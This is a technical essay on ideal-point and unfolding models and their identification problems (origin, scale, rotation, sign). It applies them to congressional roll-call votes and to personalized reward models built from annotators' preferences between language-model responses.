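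The ideal length has a definite location on the scale because the word counts, which were fixed before anyone chose, set both its zero and its unit. A linear weight on length shows that a person likes longer replies, but not how long a reply should be.

This advantage disappears if the researcher estimates the positions of the responses along with the ideal points, because shifting or rotating them all together then leaves every prediction unchanged. An ideal of 1.4 on a learned axis therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike an ideal length of 200 words.

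### PAL's two rewards

PAL uses learned positions. Chen and colleagues pass the embeddings through a function f, such as a small neural network, which maps them to a space with fewer dimensions. They offer two forms of reward, Model A and Model B.

Model A uses distance to define the reward of response y to prompt x for annotator u as −‖f(x,y) − f(aᵤ)‖², where aᵤ is the annotator's ideal point. (Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign and treat lower values as better.) Each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes shared by all annotators, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If length were the only dimension and the prototypes were at 100 and 400 words, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give an ideal of 200 words, but no annotator could have an ideal of 600. To add a new annotator, the developer keeps f and the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights.

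Model B lets the ideal depend on the prompt, since the same person may want a short answer to a factual question and a long one to a request for a story. Each prototype is now a function that turns a prompt into a vector. The annotator's vector z is a weighted average of these vectors, and the reward is the inner product of z with f(y). Model B still has a best response, even though an inner product normally means that more is always better, because Chen and colleagues scale the vectors to length one. The squared distance between two such vectors equals 2 minus twice their inner product, so the response with the highest inner product is also the nearest to z.

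Using networks of only two layers on top of existing models, PAL matched the accuracy of strong baselines closely enough to be competitive on Summary (comparisons of text summaries), Pick-a-Pic (comparisons of generated images) and a partly synthetic dataset built from Anthropic's Personas. These results are stronger evidence for the method's efficiency than for ideal points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rigid rubrics behind current datasets suppress differences between people. A flexible f can also produce squared features even when the final step is an inner product. Accurate predictions alone therefore can't show that annotators prefer a certain amount of a quality to both more and less of it.

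### Votes that unite both extremes

In early 2019 the House of Representatives voted on a spending bill to avert another partial government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it did not fund a border wall, and some left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did not cut border detention funding enough. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) studies votes like this, in which both extremes oppose a moderate proposal for opposite reasons.

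The standard one-dimensional model cannot produce such a vote. Its probability of a Yea, F(βx − α), either only rises or only falls from left to right. If moderate Democrats are more likely to vote Yea than left-wing Democrats, Republicans must be more likely still. Quadratic utility has a peak, but the difference between the utilities of two options is linear in the member's position x. At best, the model can set β near zero and treat the vote as uninformative about ideology. If a left-wing member often votes with the Republicans, the model moves that member's estimated position toward theirs.

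This happened to the Squad, a group of left-wing House Democrats. DW-NOMINATE, a later version of Poole and Rosenthal's program, placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among the most conservative tenth of House Democrats in the 116th Congress (2019–2021). *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) reports that in the next Congress, the standard model ranked the Squad's six members between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House.

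Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's remedy is an unfolding model, in which support for a proposal peaks at some position and falls off on both sides. They adapted one from psychology that distinguishes disagreeing "from below" and "from above", and adds the two probabilities to get the probability of a No vote. It needs one more parameter per proposal than the standard model. If the peak lies far outside the range of members' positions, support rises or falls steadily across the chamber, as in the standard model. On data simulated from the standard model, the positions estimated by the two models correlated at 0.999.

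In the 116th House, the unfolding model moved the four members who then made up the Squad from the middle of the chamber to its left end. It also moved other prominent progressives, including Pramila Jayapal and Ro Khanna, well to the left. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery estimate that nearly 17% of that House's roll calls had a peak or a dip, and that the share ranged from about a tenth to a third across both chambers from the 110th to the 116th Congress.

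Lei and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, derive a similar model from the spatial theory of voting by adding a third option. There is one Yea position with a Nay position on either side of it. One Nay can stand for the status quo, and the other for a more extreme policy that some members would rather hold out for. Utilities are quadratic, and a member votes Yea only if Yea beats both Nays. In their logistic version, the probability of a Yea is

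exp(−(x − ζ)²) / [exp(−(x − ζ)²) + exp(−(x − ψ₁)²) + exp(−(x − ψ₂)²)],

where ζ is the Yea position and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the Nay positions. With Yea at 0 and the Nays at −2 and 2, a member at 0 votes Yea with probability 0.96, members at −1 and 1 with probability 0.50, and members at −2 and 2 with probability 0.02. Moving one Nay off to infinity gives back the standard model.

Lei and Rodríguez fitted the version with normal noise to every House from 1987 to 2022. On a measure that penalizes complexity, it beat the standard model in every House, and it beat Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model in all but three, where the gap was very small.

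Fowler and Lewis instead explain the same votes as protests, in which a majority-party member votes No on a bill that he or she prefers to the status quo. Their model allows protests only when at least 90% of the member's party votes Yea, and it estimates a separate protest rate for each member. Protests are rare, about 1% to 3% of votes according to UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*. Yet accounting for them puts all six Squad members among the seven most liberal members of the House. The model can also distinguish Ocasio-Cortez from Barbara Lee, who is about as liberal but rarely protests, whereas an unfolding model has to treat two members at the same position alike. Both approaches put the Squad on the left, so that result doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

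Opposition from both ends of one dimension can be confused with the effect of a second dimension. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated ordinary two-dimensional voting and found that their model recovered the first dimension, so a second dimension does not always produce a false finding of opposition from both ends. They concede that it could do so if it tracks extremity, as when party loyalty weakens toward the edges of a party. The reverse mistake is possible when a researcher adds a second dimension to a linear model. Support that peaks at δ can be written as −(x − δ)², which is linear in x and x². A two-dimensional linear model can therefore reproduce the results of a one-dimensional unfolding model by placing people along a parabola, with extremity as the second axis. A researcher who finds such an arc may have one value dimension rather than two.

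### Looking for the pattern in comparisons

Annotators with quadratic utilities on one dimension cannot produce this pattern when they choose between two responses, because those are their only options. The pattern can appear when they compare a response with one they have in mind. For example, a devout annotator and a militantly secular one may both give a balanced reply about religion a thumbs down, because each compares it with the reply they wanted. Ratings against a fixed threshold can produce the same pattern, as can records of whether someone picked the balanced reply from a set that also contains a religious and a secular one. Splitting that choice into pairs removes the peak, because the balanced reply is then compared with one other reply at a time.

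To test for the pattern, a researcher needs an item that many people judged and a measure of each person's position. The researcher regresses the choice on position and squared position, then checks whether the squared term improves predictions for people left out of the fit. If only ten or so people judged each item, as in much of Community Alignment's shared set, the researcher will have to pool similar items, such as all those with a balanced reply.

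Position should be measured outside the model being tested, for example with a survey of values, because a standard model may already have moved the extremists to the middle, which would hide the pattern. The alternative is to fit an unfolding model as well and compare how well the two predict held-out choices.

An unfolding model may improve only slightly on the standard model. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery gave 2,621 people ten statements about immigration, some of them moderate enough to draw disagreement from both sides. The two moderate items they highlight were nearly uninformative under the standard model but not under the unfolding model. Even so, the two models' estimates of people's positions correlated at 0.936, and the correlation with self-reported ideology rose only from 0.618 to 0.627 with the unfolding model.

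### Squared distance and true distance

*Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection to the standard utilities, which is that they do not give true distances. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Squared distance violates this rule. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. The bell-shaped curve in NOMINATE does not give a true distance either. Lee and colleagues argue that this undermines comparisons of party cohesion and searches for factions.

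One proposed model uses ordinary straight-line distance. Each bill has a single position, and support falls with a member's distance from it. The model also includes terms for the bill's popularity and for how often the member votes Yea. On 1,225 roll calls from the 118th House, it classified 80% of votes correctly, against 72% for the standard model. Its APRE was 0.45, against 0.23. APRE is the share of errors a model eliminates compared with always guessing the majority vote. In simulations with five factions, the proposed model also separated the factions more cleanly.

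The triangle inequality is probably not the reason for the better fit. A model that gives each bill one position, with support falling in every direction from it, is an unfolding model, and the 118th House had votes that require one. For example, the Squad and the right-wing Freedom Caucus were the main supporters of resolutions to withdraw troops from Syria and Somalia. The 72% is also far below the standard model's 89.9% for the 106th House, although that figure includes the kind of lopsided votes that Lee and colleagues left out.

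Researchers who use a quadratic utility can still measure the straight-line distance between any two ideal points, because the points are coordinates. Squaring distances leaves the nearer of two options the same but changes how sure people are of their choice, especially when both options are far from what they want. The table gives the probability that annotators with three different ideals choose 250 words over 100, when distance is in hundreds of words and the bell curve has a height of 4 and a standard deviation of 100 words.

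| Utility | Ideal of 200 words | Ideal of 300 words | Ideal of 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus squared distance | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Minus distance | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Bell curve | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The annotator who wants 1,000 words is certain under the first utility, no surer than the 300-word annotator under the second, and indifferent under the third. The bell curve thus allows for extremists who vote almost at random on moderate bills, but not for extremists who reliably vote against the nearer option. Its allowance for near-random voting helps explain why correcting for protest votes changes NOMINATE's scores less than the standard model's, as Fowler and Lewis found. To select a utility for preference data, a researcher could check how consistently people choose between two responses that are both far from their taste.

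### How much of the answer comes from the assumed shape

All three curves in the table are symmetric, so an option 100 words too short is as bad as one 100 words too long. *Rationalizable voting* (Kalandrakis, 2010) proves that roll-call scaling depends heavily on this kind of assumption. For any record of votes, and any ideal points assigned to the legislators on a single line, there are positions for the Yea and Nay options and a utility function for each legislator that reproduce every vote without random error. The utilities are strictly concave, meaning that each has a single peak and falls faster the farther one moves from it, but they need not be symmetric.

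The proof places all the ideal points in the middle of the line, with one option from each vote to their left and the other to their right. The options are nested, so that the first vote's options enclose the second's, and so on inward. Every legislator then prefers inner options to outer ones. But whether a legislator prefers the left or the right option in a given vote depends on which side his or her utility falls faster, and that is free to vary, so any pattern of votes will fit.

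Kalandrakis (2006), in *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points*, illustrates this with the 108th Senate. One of the made-up maps fits all 675 roll calls perfectly, even though it puts the most liberal and the most conservative senator together at the far left and two moderates from opposite parties at the far right. The theorem concerns the claim that a senator's position is the policy he or she likes best. Kalandrakis does not deny that the usual estimates are a good summary of who votes with whom.

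Annotators' choices raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an annotator wants 200 words but dislikes short replies much more than long ones, and so picks 400 words over 100. A symmetric utility wrongly places this annotator's ideal above 250 words. If we assume only that the utility is single-peaked, the choice implies only that the ideal is above 100. For the annotator who picked 250 words over both 100 and 500, dropping symmetry widens the range of possible ideals from 175–375 words to 100–500.

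The scale also matters. A person who is indifferent between 100 and 400 words has an ideal of 250 if utility is symmetric in words, but 200 if it is symmetric in the logarithm of words. In one dimension, having a single peak doesn't depend on the scale, but symmetry and concavity do.

Kalandrakis's result holds only if the options could be anywhere. When their positions are known, choices limit where a person's ideal point can be, and can show that the person has none. For example, someone who reliably picks both 100-word and 500-word responses over 300-word ones does not have a single-peaked utility over length. Reward modelers can see the text of every response, so in principle they are much better placed than political scientists to draw such conclusions.

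This answers the objection for word counts. For a value such as traditionalism it does so only partly, because a learned function has to assign each text a position. That function is far more constrained than in the theorem, since it must place every response by the same rule and can be tested on responses nobody has judged. A linear map from a fixed embedding is more constrained than PAL's neural network. But the better predictions that result don't show that utilities are symmetric. Kalandrakis also found that, in two or more dimensions, even knowing that the same option appears in several votes does not restrict the ideal points if the option's position is unknown.

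Kalandrakis suggests getting the positions from a source other than the votes, such as expert surveys. In one dimension, the order of the options is enough, so raters could sort responses from most traditional to most secular before the modeler looks at anyone's choices. Each choice then rules out some ideal points under any single-peaked utility, and choices between neighboring responses rule out the most. People also make the most mistakes on these choices, so an annotator would need to judge several pairs of each kind.

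## Why origin, scale, rotation and sign are not determined by the data

Even after a researcher has chosen a utility function, people's choices do not determine anyone's coordinates on the map. The researcher can shift, stretch, rotate or reflect the map, adjust the vote parameters or the basis rewards to match, and get exactly the same predictions. More data do not help, because every version of the map fits any data equally well. Before interpreting "dimension 2", we therefore need to know which features of a fitted model are the same in every version.

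### Four ways to change the map

In one dimension, the probability of a Yea depends only on βx − α. For the earlier roll call with β = 1.6 and α = 0.32, and the legislator at x = 0.7, βx − α is 0.8. The table shows three changes that keep this value the same.

| Change | x | β | α | βx − α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Add 1 to every position | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.92 | 0.8 |
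| Multiply every position by 10 | 7 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Swap left and right | −0.7 | −1.6 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

Adding a constant c to every position adds βc to βx, and raising α by βc cancels the change. In *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005) point out that a scale from −4 to 4 could equally run from −104 to −96.

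If we multiply every position x by k and divide every β by k, the model's predictions do not change. The noise sets the unit for the product βx, but not how to split that product between the person and the vote. Reflection is the case k = −1. Bafumi and colleagues note that reflection is not a problem in educational testing, because each question has a correct answer, which shows which end of the scale is high ability. Roll calls and choices between a religious reply and a secular one have no correct answer to fix the direction of the scale.

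Rotation requires at least two dimensions. Suppose a person is at x = (1, 0.5), and a comparison has β = (1.2, 0.4) and α = 0.4. Then β'x = 1.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4, so β'x − α = 1, and the logistic function gives a probability of 0.73. Now turn both vectors counterclockwise by 30 degrees. A point (a, b) moves to (0.866a − 0.5b, 0.5a + 0.866b), which gives

- x = (0.616, 0.933)
- β = (0.839, 0.946)

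The new β'x is 0.839 × 0.616 + 0.946 × 0.933, which is still 1.4 apart from rounding, so the probability is still 0.73. But the person's coordinate on dimension 1 has dropped from 1 to 0.62, and the coordinate on dimension 2 has risen from 0.5 to 0.93. Rankings can also change. For example, a second person at (0.8, −0.4) starts below the first on dimension 1 and ends above, at 0.89.

We can also shear the map, which means sliding points sideways by an amount that depends on their height. Starting again from the original coordinates, we add each person's second coordinate to the first, so x becomes (1.5, 0.5). If β becomes (1.2, −0.8), β'x is still 1.4, but the comparison's discrimination on dimension 2 changes from positive to negative.

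All these changes are cases of one formula. For any invertible d × d matrix A and any vector c, replace

- x with Ax + c
- β with (A')⁻¹β
- α with α + β'A⁻¹c

The new β'x is β'A⁻¹(Ax + c) = β'x + β'A⁻¹c, and the new α subtracts the extra term.

Clinton and colleagues explain the problem by noting that shifts and rotations preserve the distances between legislators and policies. Their algebra also allows any other invertible matrix, including ones that change distances. This is possible in a model based on distance because nobody observes the Yea and Nay positions. For any α and any nonzero β, some pair of positions produces them, so a stretched or sheared map of the legislators always has a matching map of the policies. In two or more dimensions, then, we cannot tell from the votes alone whether one party is more tightly clustered than another.

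Measured distances leave less freedom than binary comparisons. Bakker and Poole (2013), in *Bayesian Metric Multidimensional Scaling*, reconstruct a map of five American cities from the driving distances between them. The map can come out upside down or mirrored, but stretching it would make the distances wrong.

### Counting the restrictions

The matrix A contains d² numbers and the vector c contains d, so a researcher needs d² + d = d(d + 1) independent restrictions to determine the map. Clinton and colleagues report that Douglas Rivers derived the conditions in a 2003 manuscript. A researcher can meet them by fixing the positions of d + 1 people, since each has d coordinates. In one dimension, the researcher could fix Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1. In two dimensions, this approach requires fixing three people, and thus six coordinates.

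The three people must form a triangle, as Jackman specifies in *analysis of educational testing data and roll call data with IRT models*, the R documentation for a program that fits these models. If all three are on a line, the researcher can still stretch the map away from that line, or reflect it across the line, without moving any of them.

In one dimension, setting the mean position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 fixes the origin and scale but not the sign, because the mirror image has the same mean and standard deviation. Statisticians call this local identification, meaning that no small change to the map that meets these two restrictions preserves the fit, though a large one may. Fixing two people at different points also rules out the mirror image, so the identification is global.

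The same standardization is not enough in two dimensions. Fixing two means and two standard deviations gives four restrictions, and requiring the two coordinates to be uncorrelated across people gives a fifth, but the map can still rotate. Sohn (2017), in *Measuring Ideology, Dimensionality and Polarization in Politics*, adds a sixth by requiring the votes' discriminations on the two dimensions to be orthogonal, meaning that their products sum to zero across votes. Sohn applies the zero-mean condition to the discriminations, but it has to apply to the positions, because shifting the origin changes α and leaves β unchanged.

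Restrictions that only select one of the equivalent maps do not worsen the fit. Further restrictions can worsen it, because they may exclude every map that fits best.

In a low-rank reward model without an intercept, the data determine the origin of the annotators' weights. Suppose we add a vector c to every annotator's weights. The log-odds of choosing y₁ then change by Δ'Vc, which varies from one comparison to the next, and the model has no α to absorb the change. An annotator whose weights are all zero is indifferent between any two responses, whatever axes we choose.

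The remaining indeterminacy comes from replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w, where R is any invertible K × K matrix. This leaves the reward unchanged, because the reward depends only on the product and (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. Since R has K² entries, the model needs K² restrictions, or 64 with eight basis rewards. Fixing the weights of K annotators would supply these restrictions, provided that no annotator's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

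The two counts agree when one basis reward serves as an intercept. If every annotator has a weight of 1 on the last basis reward, the change of axes must keep that weight at 1, which fixes one row of R⁻¹ and leaves K² − K numbers free. With d = K − 1, this equals d(d + 1), the same count as for roll calls.

A reward based on distance from an ideal point, such as PAL's Model A, needs fewer restrictions. Each response has the same position in every comparison, so stretching the map generally changes the predictions. Only shifts, rotations and reflections leave them unchanged.

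| Model | Changes that preserve every prediction | Restrictions needed | In two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-call model with free α | Shift and any invertible matrix | d(d + 1) | 6 |
| Low-rank reward, no intercept | Any invertible matrix | K² | 4 |
| Distance from an ideal point, with learned positions | Shift, rotation and reflection | d(d + 1)/2 | 3 |

These counts secure local identification. Mirror images may remain, depending on which restrictions the researcher chooses.

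LoRe, the low-rank method of Bose and colleagues, also requires each annotator's weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Eldagla and colleagues dropped this rule so that annotators could dislike a basis reward, and they say the model loses identifiability as a result. But the rule only reduces the freedom to change the basis rewards without changing any annotator's reward. Suppose we replace two basis rewards v₁ and v₂ with 1.5v₁ − 0.5v₂ and 1.5v₂ − 0.5v₁, which are farther apart. An annotator with weights (1, 0) now has weights (0.75, 0.25) and exactly the same reward. Every annotator's new weights are still nonnegative and sum to 1. Without a further restriction on V, a modeler can always spread the basis rewards this way.

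### What a normal prior settles

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, to produce a posterior distribution. *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation* (Jackman, 2001) gives every legislator's position a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and variance 1 on each dimension and no correlation between dimensions. This prior settles the scale and the origin, because multiplying all positions by ten or moving everyone to around 100 would make the positions implausible under it.

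It does so only approximately. *Legislators*, a tutorial on fitting these models, notes that the average position in any one posterior draw need not be exactly 0, which exaggerates the uncertainty about individual legislators. The tutorial corrects this by standardizing the positions within every draw.

The prior does not determine the sign or order of the dimensions. Jackman counts eight equivalent solutions in two dimensions. We can reverse the sign of either column of coordinates and swap the columns, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. *Model Identification in IRT and Factor Analysis Models* (Farouni, 2015) shows that D dimensions have 2ᴰ sign patterns and D! orderings. The number of equivalent solutions is therefore 2ᴰ × D!, which is 48 in three dimensions and more than ten million in eight.

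A rotation by 30 degrees isn't among the eight, but it can be just as good a solution. In the earlier example, the person's squared distance from the origin is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 before the rotation and 0.616² + 0.933² = 1.25 after it. The squared length of β is 1.6 both times. A normal prior with the same variance in every direction and no correlations is spherical, meaning the plausibility it assigns to a point depends only on the point's distance from the center. If the priors on people and on votes are both spherical, rotating everything by 30 degrees, or by any other angle, changes neither the priors nor the fit to the data, so the posterior is as high as before.

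Jackman gave nearly all the vote parameters a spherical normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100. If all of them have such a prior, the posterior for the person in the example has a circular ridge of radius 1.12 around the origin rather than eight separate peaks. The eight solutions are points on that ridge.

Exactly eight equivalent solutions remain only when the prior favors the axes over the directions between them but treats the axes alike. One such prior makes β less plausible as |β₁| + |β₂| grows. For a vote with β = (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the sum from 1 to 1.41, so the rotated β is less plausible. Reversing signs or swapping the axes leaves the sum unchanged. If the prior on β is instead normal with variance 100 on the first dimension and 1 on the second, swapping the axes also makes the solution less plausible, and only the four sign patterns remain.

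When Jackman first fitted two dimensions to the 105th Senate (1997–1998), using vague priors, the posterior peaks ran together. Jackman attributed this to the votes containing little information about a second dimension. Weak data do blur separate peaks, but with spherical priors on both people and votes, the peaks would run together however many votes there were. Jackman separated the peaks by giving two votes on NATO expansion a prior that tied those votes to the second dimension.

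The same problem arises in reward modeling. To prevent overfitting, a modeler may penalize the sum of the squared entries of V and of the weights. This is equivalent to putting spherical normal priors on both, so it discourages extreme stretching but leaves every rotation free. Eldagla and colleagues penalize only the products Vw̄ and Vδᵤ, the shared and personal parts of an annotator's reward direction, which leaves every invertible R free, including stretches and shears.

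### How the freedom misleads

Researchers usually summarize a posterior by averaging many draws from it. Suppose a legislator's position is 0.8 in 90% of the draws and −0.8 in the other 10%, because the sampler has crossed to the mirror-image solution, which reverses every sign. The average is 0.64, so a clear partisan looks more moderate. If the draws are split equally between the two solutions, the average is 0 for every legislator, as Bafumi and colleagues warn.

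In one dimension this rarely happens. The two mirror images are so far apart that Jackman's sampler stayed near whichever one it started from. But a researcher who starts one sampler near each image and pools the draws will still get averages near zero. When there are two dimensions and the second is weak, a single sampler can move between solutions. Bakker and Poole mapped the 90th Senate (1967–1968) in two dimensions, which gave four mirror images, so they flipped each draw to match a reference map before averaging.

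Predictions calculated from averaged parameters can be wrong even when every draw gives the right prediction. Suppose x = 0.8 and β = 2 in half the draws, x = −0.8 and β = −2 in the other half, and α = 0. Then βx = 1.6 in every draw, and the logistic probability is 0.83. But the averages of x and β are both zero, which gives a probability of 0.5. In R Documentation's *remap MCMC output via affine transformations*, Jackman recommends calculating the quantity of interest in each draw and then averaging the results. For the same reason, it makes sense to average the predicted probabilities of reward models trained from different random starting points, but not their matrices V.

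Comparing numbered dimensions across training runs is equally risky. In the earlier example with two annotators, the basis rewards were conciseness and formality. A second run might instead produce their sum as its first column and conciseness minus formality as its second.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis reward 1 | Conciseness | Conciseness + formality |
| Basis reward 2 | Formality | Conciseness − formality |
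| Weights of annotator A | (1, −0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Weights of annotator B | (−0.5, 1) | (0.25, −0.75) |
| V'Δ for the comparison | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| A's probability of choosing y₁ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B's probability of choosing y₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first run, the annotators disagree on both dimensions. In the second, they agree completely on dimension 1 and differ only on dimension 2. The annotators have not changed, so even the number of dimensions on which two people disagree depends on the choice of axes.

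Grouping annotators by their weights has a similar weakness, because a change of units may change the groups that a clustering algorithm finds. The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. For the two annotators' weights in run 1, it is −0.8. If we multiply the formality column by 10 and divide everyone's weight on it by 10, the cosine becomes −0.99, although both annotators' rewards stay the same.

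### What can be reported without fixing the axes

An invariant quantity is the same for every choice of axes that leaves the predictions unchanged. In a low-rank reward model, a researcher can report four such quantities before doing anything about the axes:

- **Predicted preferences.** These include the probability that an annotator chooses one response over another, and anything calculated from such probabilities, such as accuracy on held-out pairs or how often the model predicts that two annotators will disagree.
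- **Each annotator's whole reward direction, Vwᵤ.** This is a vector in the embedding space, so researchers can compare it between annotators and between runs that use the same embedding. To group annotators, they should use these vectors, or the scores the vectors produce, in place of the weights.
- **The subspace spanned by the basis.** This is the set of all reward directions that the model can form by mixing the columns of V. In the table above, both runs span the same plane. To compare two runs, a researcher can check how well the columns of one can be written as mixtures of the columns of the other.
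- **The population direction, Vw̄.** This is the shared part of everyone's reward.

The data do not determine the individual columns of V. Eldagla and colleagues say that a suitable R can give a column's cosine with a concept vector, such as a direction for helpfulness, any value without changing a prediction. Strictly, the column must stay within the subspace, which limits how close to the concept it can get. Reporting individual columns therefore requires a rule for choosing the axes, such as an anchor or a rotation criterion.

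Changing the origin, scale or sign of a one-dimensional roll-call map can reverse the order of the members but cannot otherwise change it. The ratio of the gap between two members to the gap between two others also stays the same. Clinton and colleagues could therefore have named Susan Collins as the median of the 106th Senate without fixing the scale or the direction, but they needed to know which end was the left to identify the 33rd senator from the left.

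The population direction requires one additional assumption. If we add the same vector to w̄ and subtract it from every δᵤ, each annotator's total weights stay the same, so the choices alone do not determine how much of the reward is shared. Eldagla and colleagues settle this with their penalty, which is λ_pop‖Vw̄‖² plus λ_δ times the average of ‖Vδᵤ‖² over annotators. Holding each annotator's reward fixed, the penalty is smallest when

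Vw̄ = [λ_δ / (λ_pop + λ_δ)] × the average of Vwᵤ over annotators.

With their settings of λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, the fraction is 0.999, so the population direction is in effect the average annotator's reward direction. It is invariant because that average is invariant.

An invariant quantity can still be hard to estimate. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues trained the model from ten random starting points, and after 1,500 steps the cosine between the resulting population directions averaged only 0.82. The runs had not finished training, and after 10,000 steps the cosine was 0.9999. A change of axes cannot explain the earlier disagreement, because the population direction does not depend on the axes.

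They also divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted each half separately. The cosine between the two population directions was only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and they predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% and 67.2% accuracy. This is probably because responses hardly differ along many of the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, so the direction can change a lot along them with little effect on any score.

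## Fixing the direction and sign of the axes

A researcher needs an axis with a known direction and a known positive end to say that one annotator values secular replies more than another does. The choices alone don't determine either, so every method of fixing them adds something else, such as knowledge about certain people or votes, a set of labels, or an assumption about the shape of the map. A good fit is not evidence that the direction and sign are right, because equivalent maps fit the choices equally well.

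### Reference people

Fixing Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1 determines the origin, scale and sign of a one-dimensional map. This assumes only that the two senators differ on that dimension. *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (2016) does the same for the 107th Senate, using two senators from opposite extremes.

If only the sign is in doubt, requiring one person's position to be positive is enough. Bafumi and colleagues, who studied the Supreme Court, suggest using a clear conservative such as Antonin Scalia and warn against a centrist such as Sandra Day O'Connor. Suppose that, with conservatives on the right, O'Connor's position has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It is then positive in 60% of the draws with that orientation and 40% of the draws from the mirror image, so requiring it to be positive keeps a mixture of both.

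Fixing two people also makes the distance between them the unit of the map, so any error in that distance affects everyone's position. Suppose two annotators have weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on a known basis reward, a gap of 1, and compare pairs of responses that differ by 1 on that reward. After 1,000 choices each, as in Congress, the standard error of the gap is about 0.09. After 67 choices each, it is about 0.35, so single annotators make poor anchors for the scale.

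With two or more dimensions, the researcher must also know who is extreme on each one. Jackman points out that this is hard when they have only a vague idea of what the extra dimensions are.

A variable that predicts position can fix the sign of an axis using information about many people. Bafumi and colleagues modeled 29 justices who served between 1954 and 2000, and centered each justice's position on δ₀ + δ₁x, where x is 1 if a Republican president nominated the justice and −1 if a Democrat did. They required δ₁ to be positive, which removes only the mirror-image solution. Republican nominees must be further right on average, but an individual justice can still fall anywhere on the axis.

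The rule fails if the predictor is only weakly related to the axis. Bafumi and colleagues check for this with a histogram of the draws of δ₁. If the draws cluster near zero, the constraint is truncating the posterior at an arbitrary point. Their median was 0.4, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.7, which they judged good enough. Otherwise they would have constrained Scalia to be to the right of the liberal William Douglas.

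For preference data, a survey question about religion could serve the same purpose as the president's party in roll-call scaling. Annotators with known commitments, such as members of a religious order, could also work if there are enough of them to average out the noise in each one's choices.

### The 105th Senate and the NATO votes

Jackman preferred to anchor votes. The analysis of 100 senators' votes on 486 roll calls in the 105th Senate shows how much an anchor affects the results. With vague priors on the votes, the model could not resolve a second dimension.

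Jackman looked for an anchor among the 40 roll calls that did not separate senators along a single dimension. Most were lopsided. Five took place on April 30, 1998, and four of those were about admitting Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to NATO. From these four, Jackman chose vote 111, on a proposal to wait until the three countries had joined the European Union, and vote 117, on final passage, which carried 80 to 19. Only six senators voted the same way on both, so the two votes seemed to measure the same division, with a yes on one corresponding to a no on the other.

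Jackman gave the discrimination vector β of vote 117 a normal prior with mean (0, 4), and that of vote 111 a normal prior with mean (0, −4). The variance was 0.01 on the first dimension and 4 on the second.

- The small variance stops the rotation. It keeps each vote's β on the first dimension within about 0.2 of zero, and if β has length 4, turning the axes by more than about three degrees would break that limit.
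- The means of 4 and −4 set the sign, so that support for NATO expansion goes with a higher position on dimension 2. Each prior alone leaves a probability of about 2.5% that its vote has the wrong sign.

These priors covered four of the 972 discrimination parameters, and the rest kept vague priors. A prior on only one of the two votes gave almost identical results.

The second dimension now came out clearly, though it added less than a percentage point to classification accuracy. Of the 486 votes, 189 separated senators along it, and 38 separated them along it alone. Those 38 show what the axis is about, and most of the reasonably close ones had nothing to do with NATO. Here are some of them:

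| Vote | Yea–Nay | β on dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items in a disaster spending bill, March 1998 | 61–31 | 11.9 |
| Resolution on trade issues, July 1998 | 71–28 | 11.7 |
| Market Access Program (promoting US goods abroad), July 1998 | 70–29 | 11.5 |
| Senators' pay, October 1997 | 55–45 | 9.7 |
| "Fast track" for trade agreements, November 1997 | 68–31 | 8.0 |
| NATO expansion, April 1998 | 41–59 | −6.5 |

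Trade, especially in farm goods, dominated Jackman's list. Jackman called the axis "free-trade/internationalist" but noted that the label does not cover everything on it. A name based on the axis's anchors would have been something like "defense".

Once the anchor fixed the direction of the axis, the data determined which other votes lined up with it. Rotation preserves the angles between votes' discrimination vectors, so the finding that trade and NATO divided senators in similar ways does not depend on the anchor.

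The coordinates depend on the choice of anchors. Potthoff (2018), in *Estimating Ideal Points from Roll-Call Data*, calls the usual identifying assumptions "arbitrary, yet consequential", and objects to Jackman's anchors in particular because a different pair would give different results. Another 151 votes in the 105th Senate separated senators on both dimensions. If Jackman had tied the second axis to a vote that separated them equally on both, the axes would have turned by 45 degrees, and a conservative senator who is neutral on trade would have moved from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The senator's predicted votes would be the same, but a reader of the map would take the senator for a committed free-trader.

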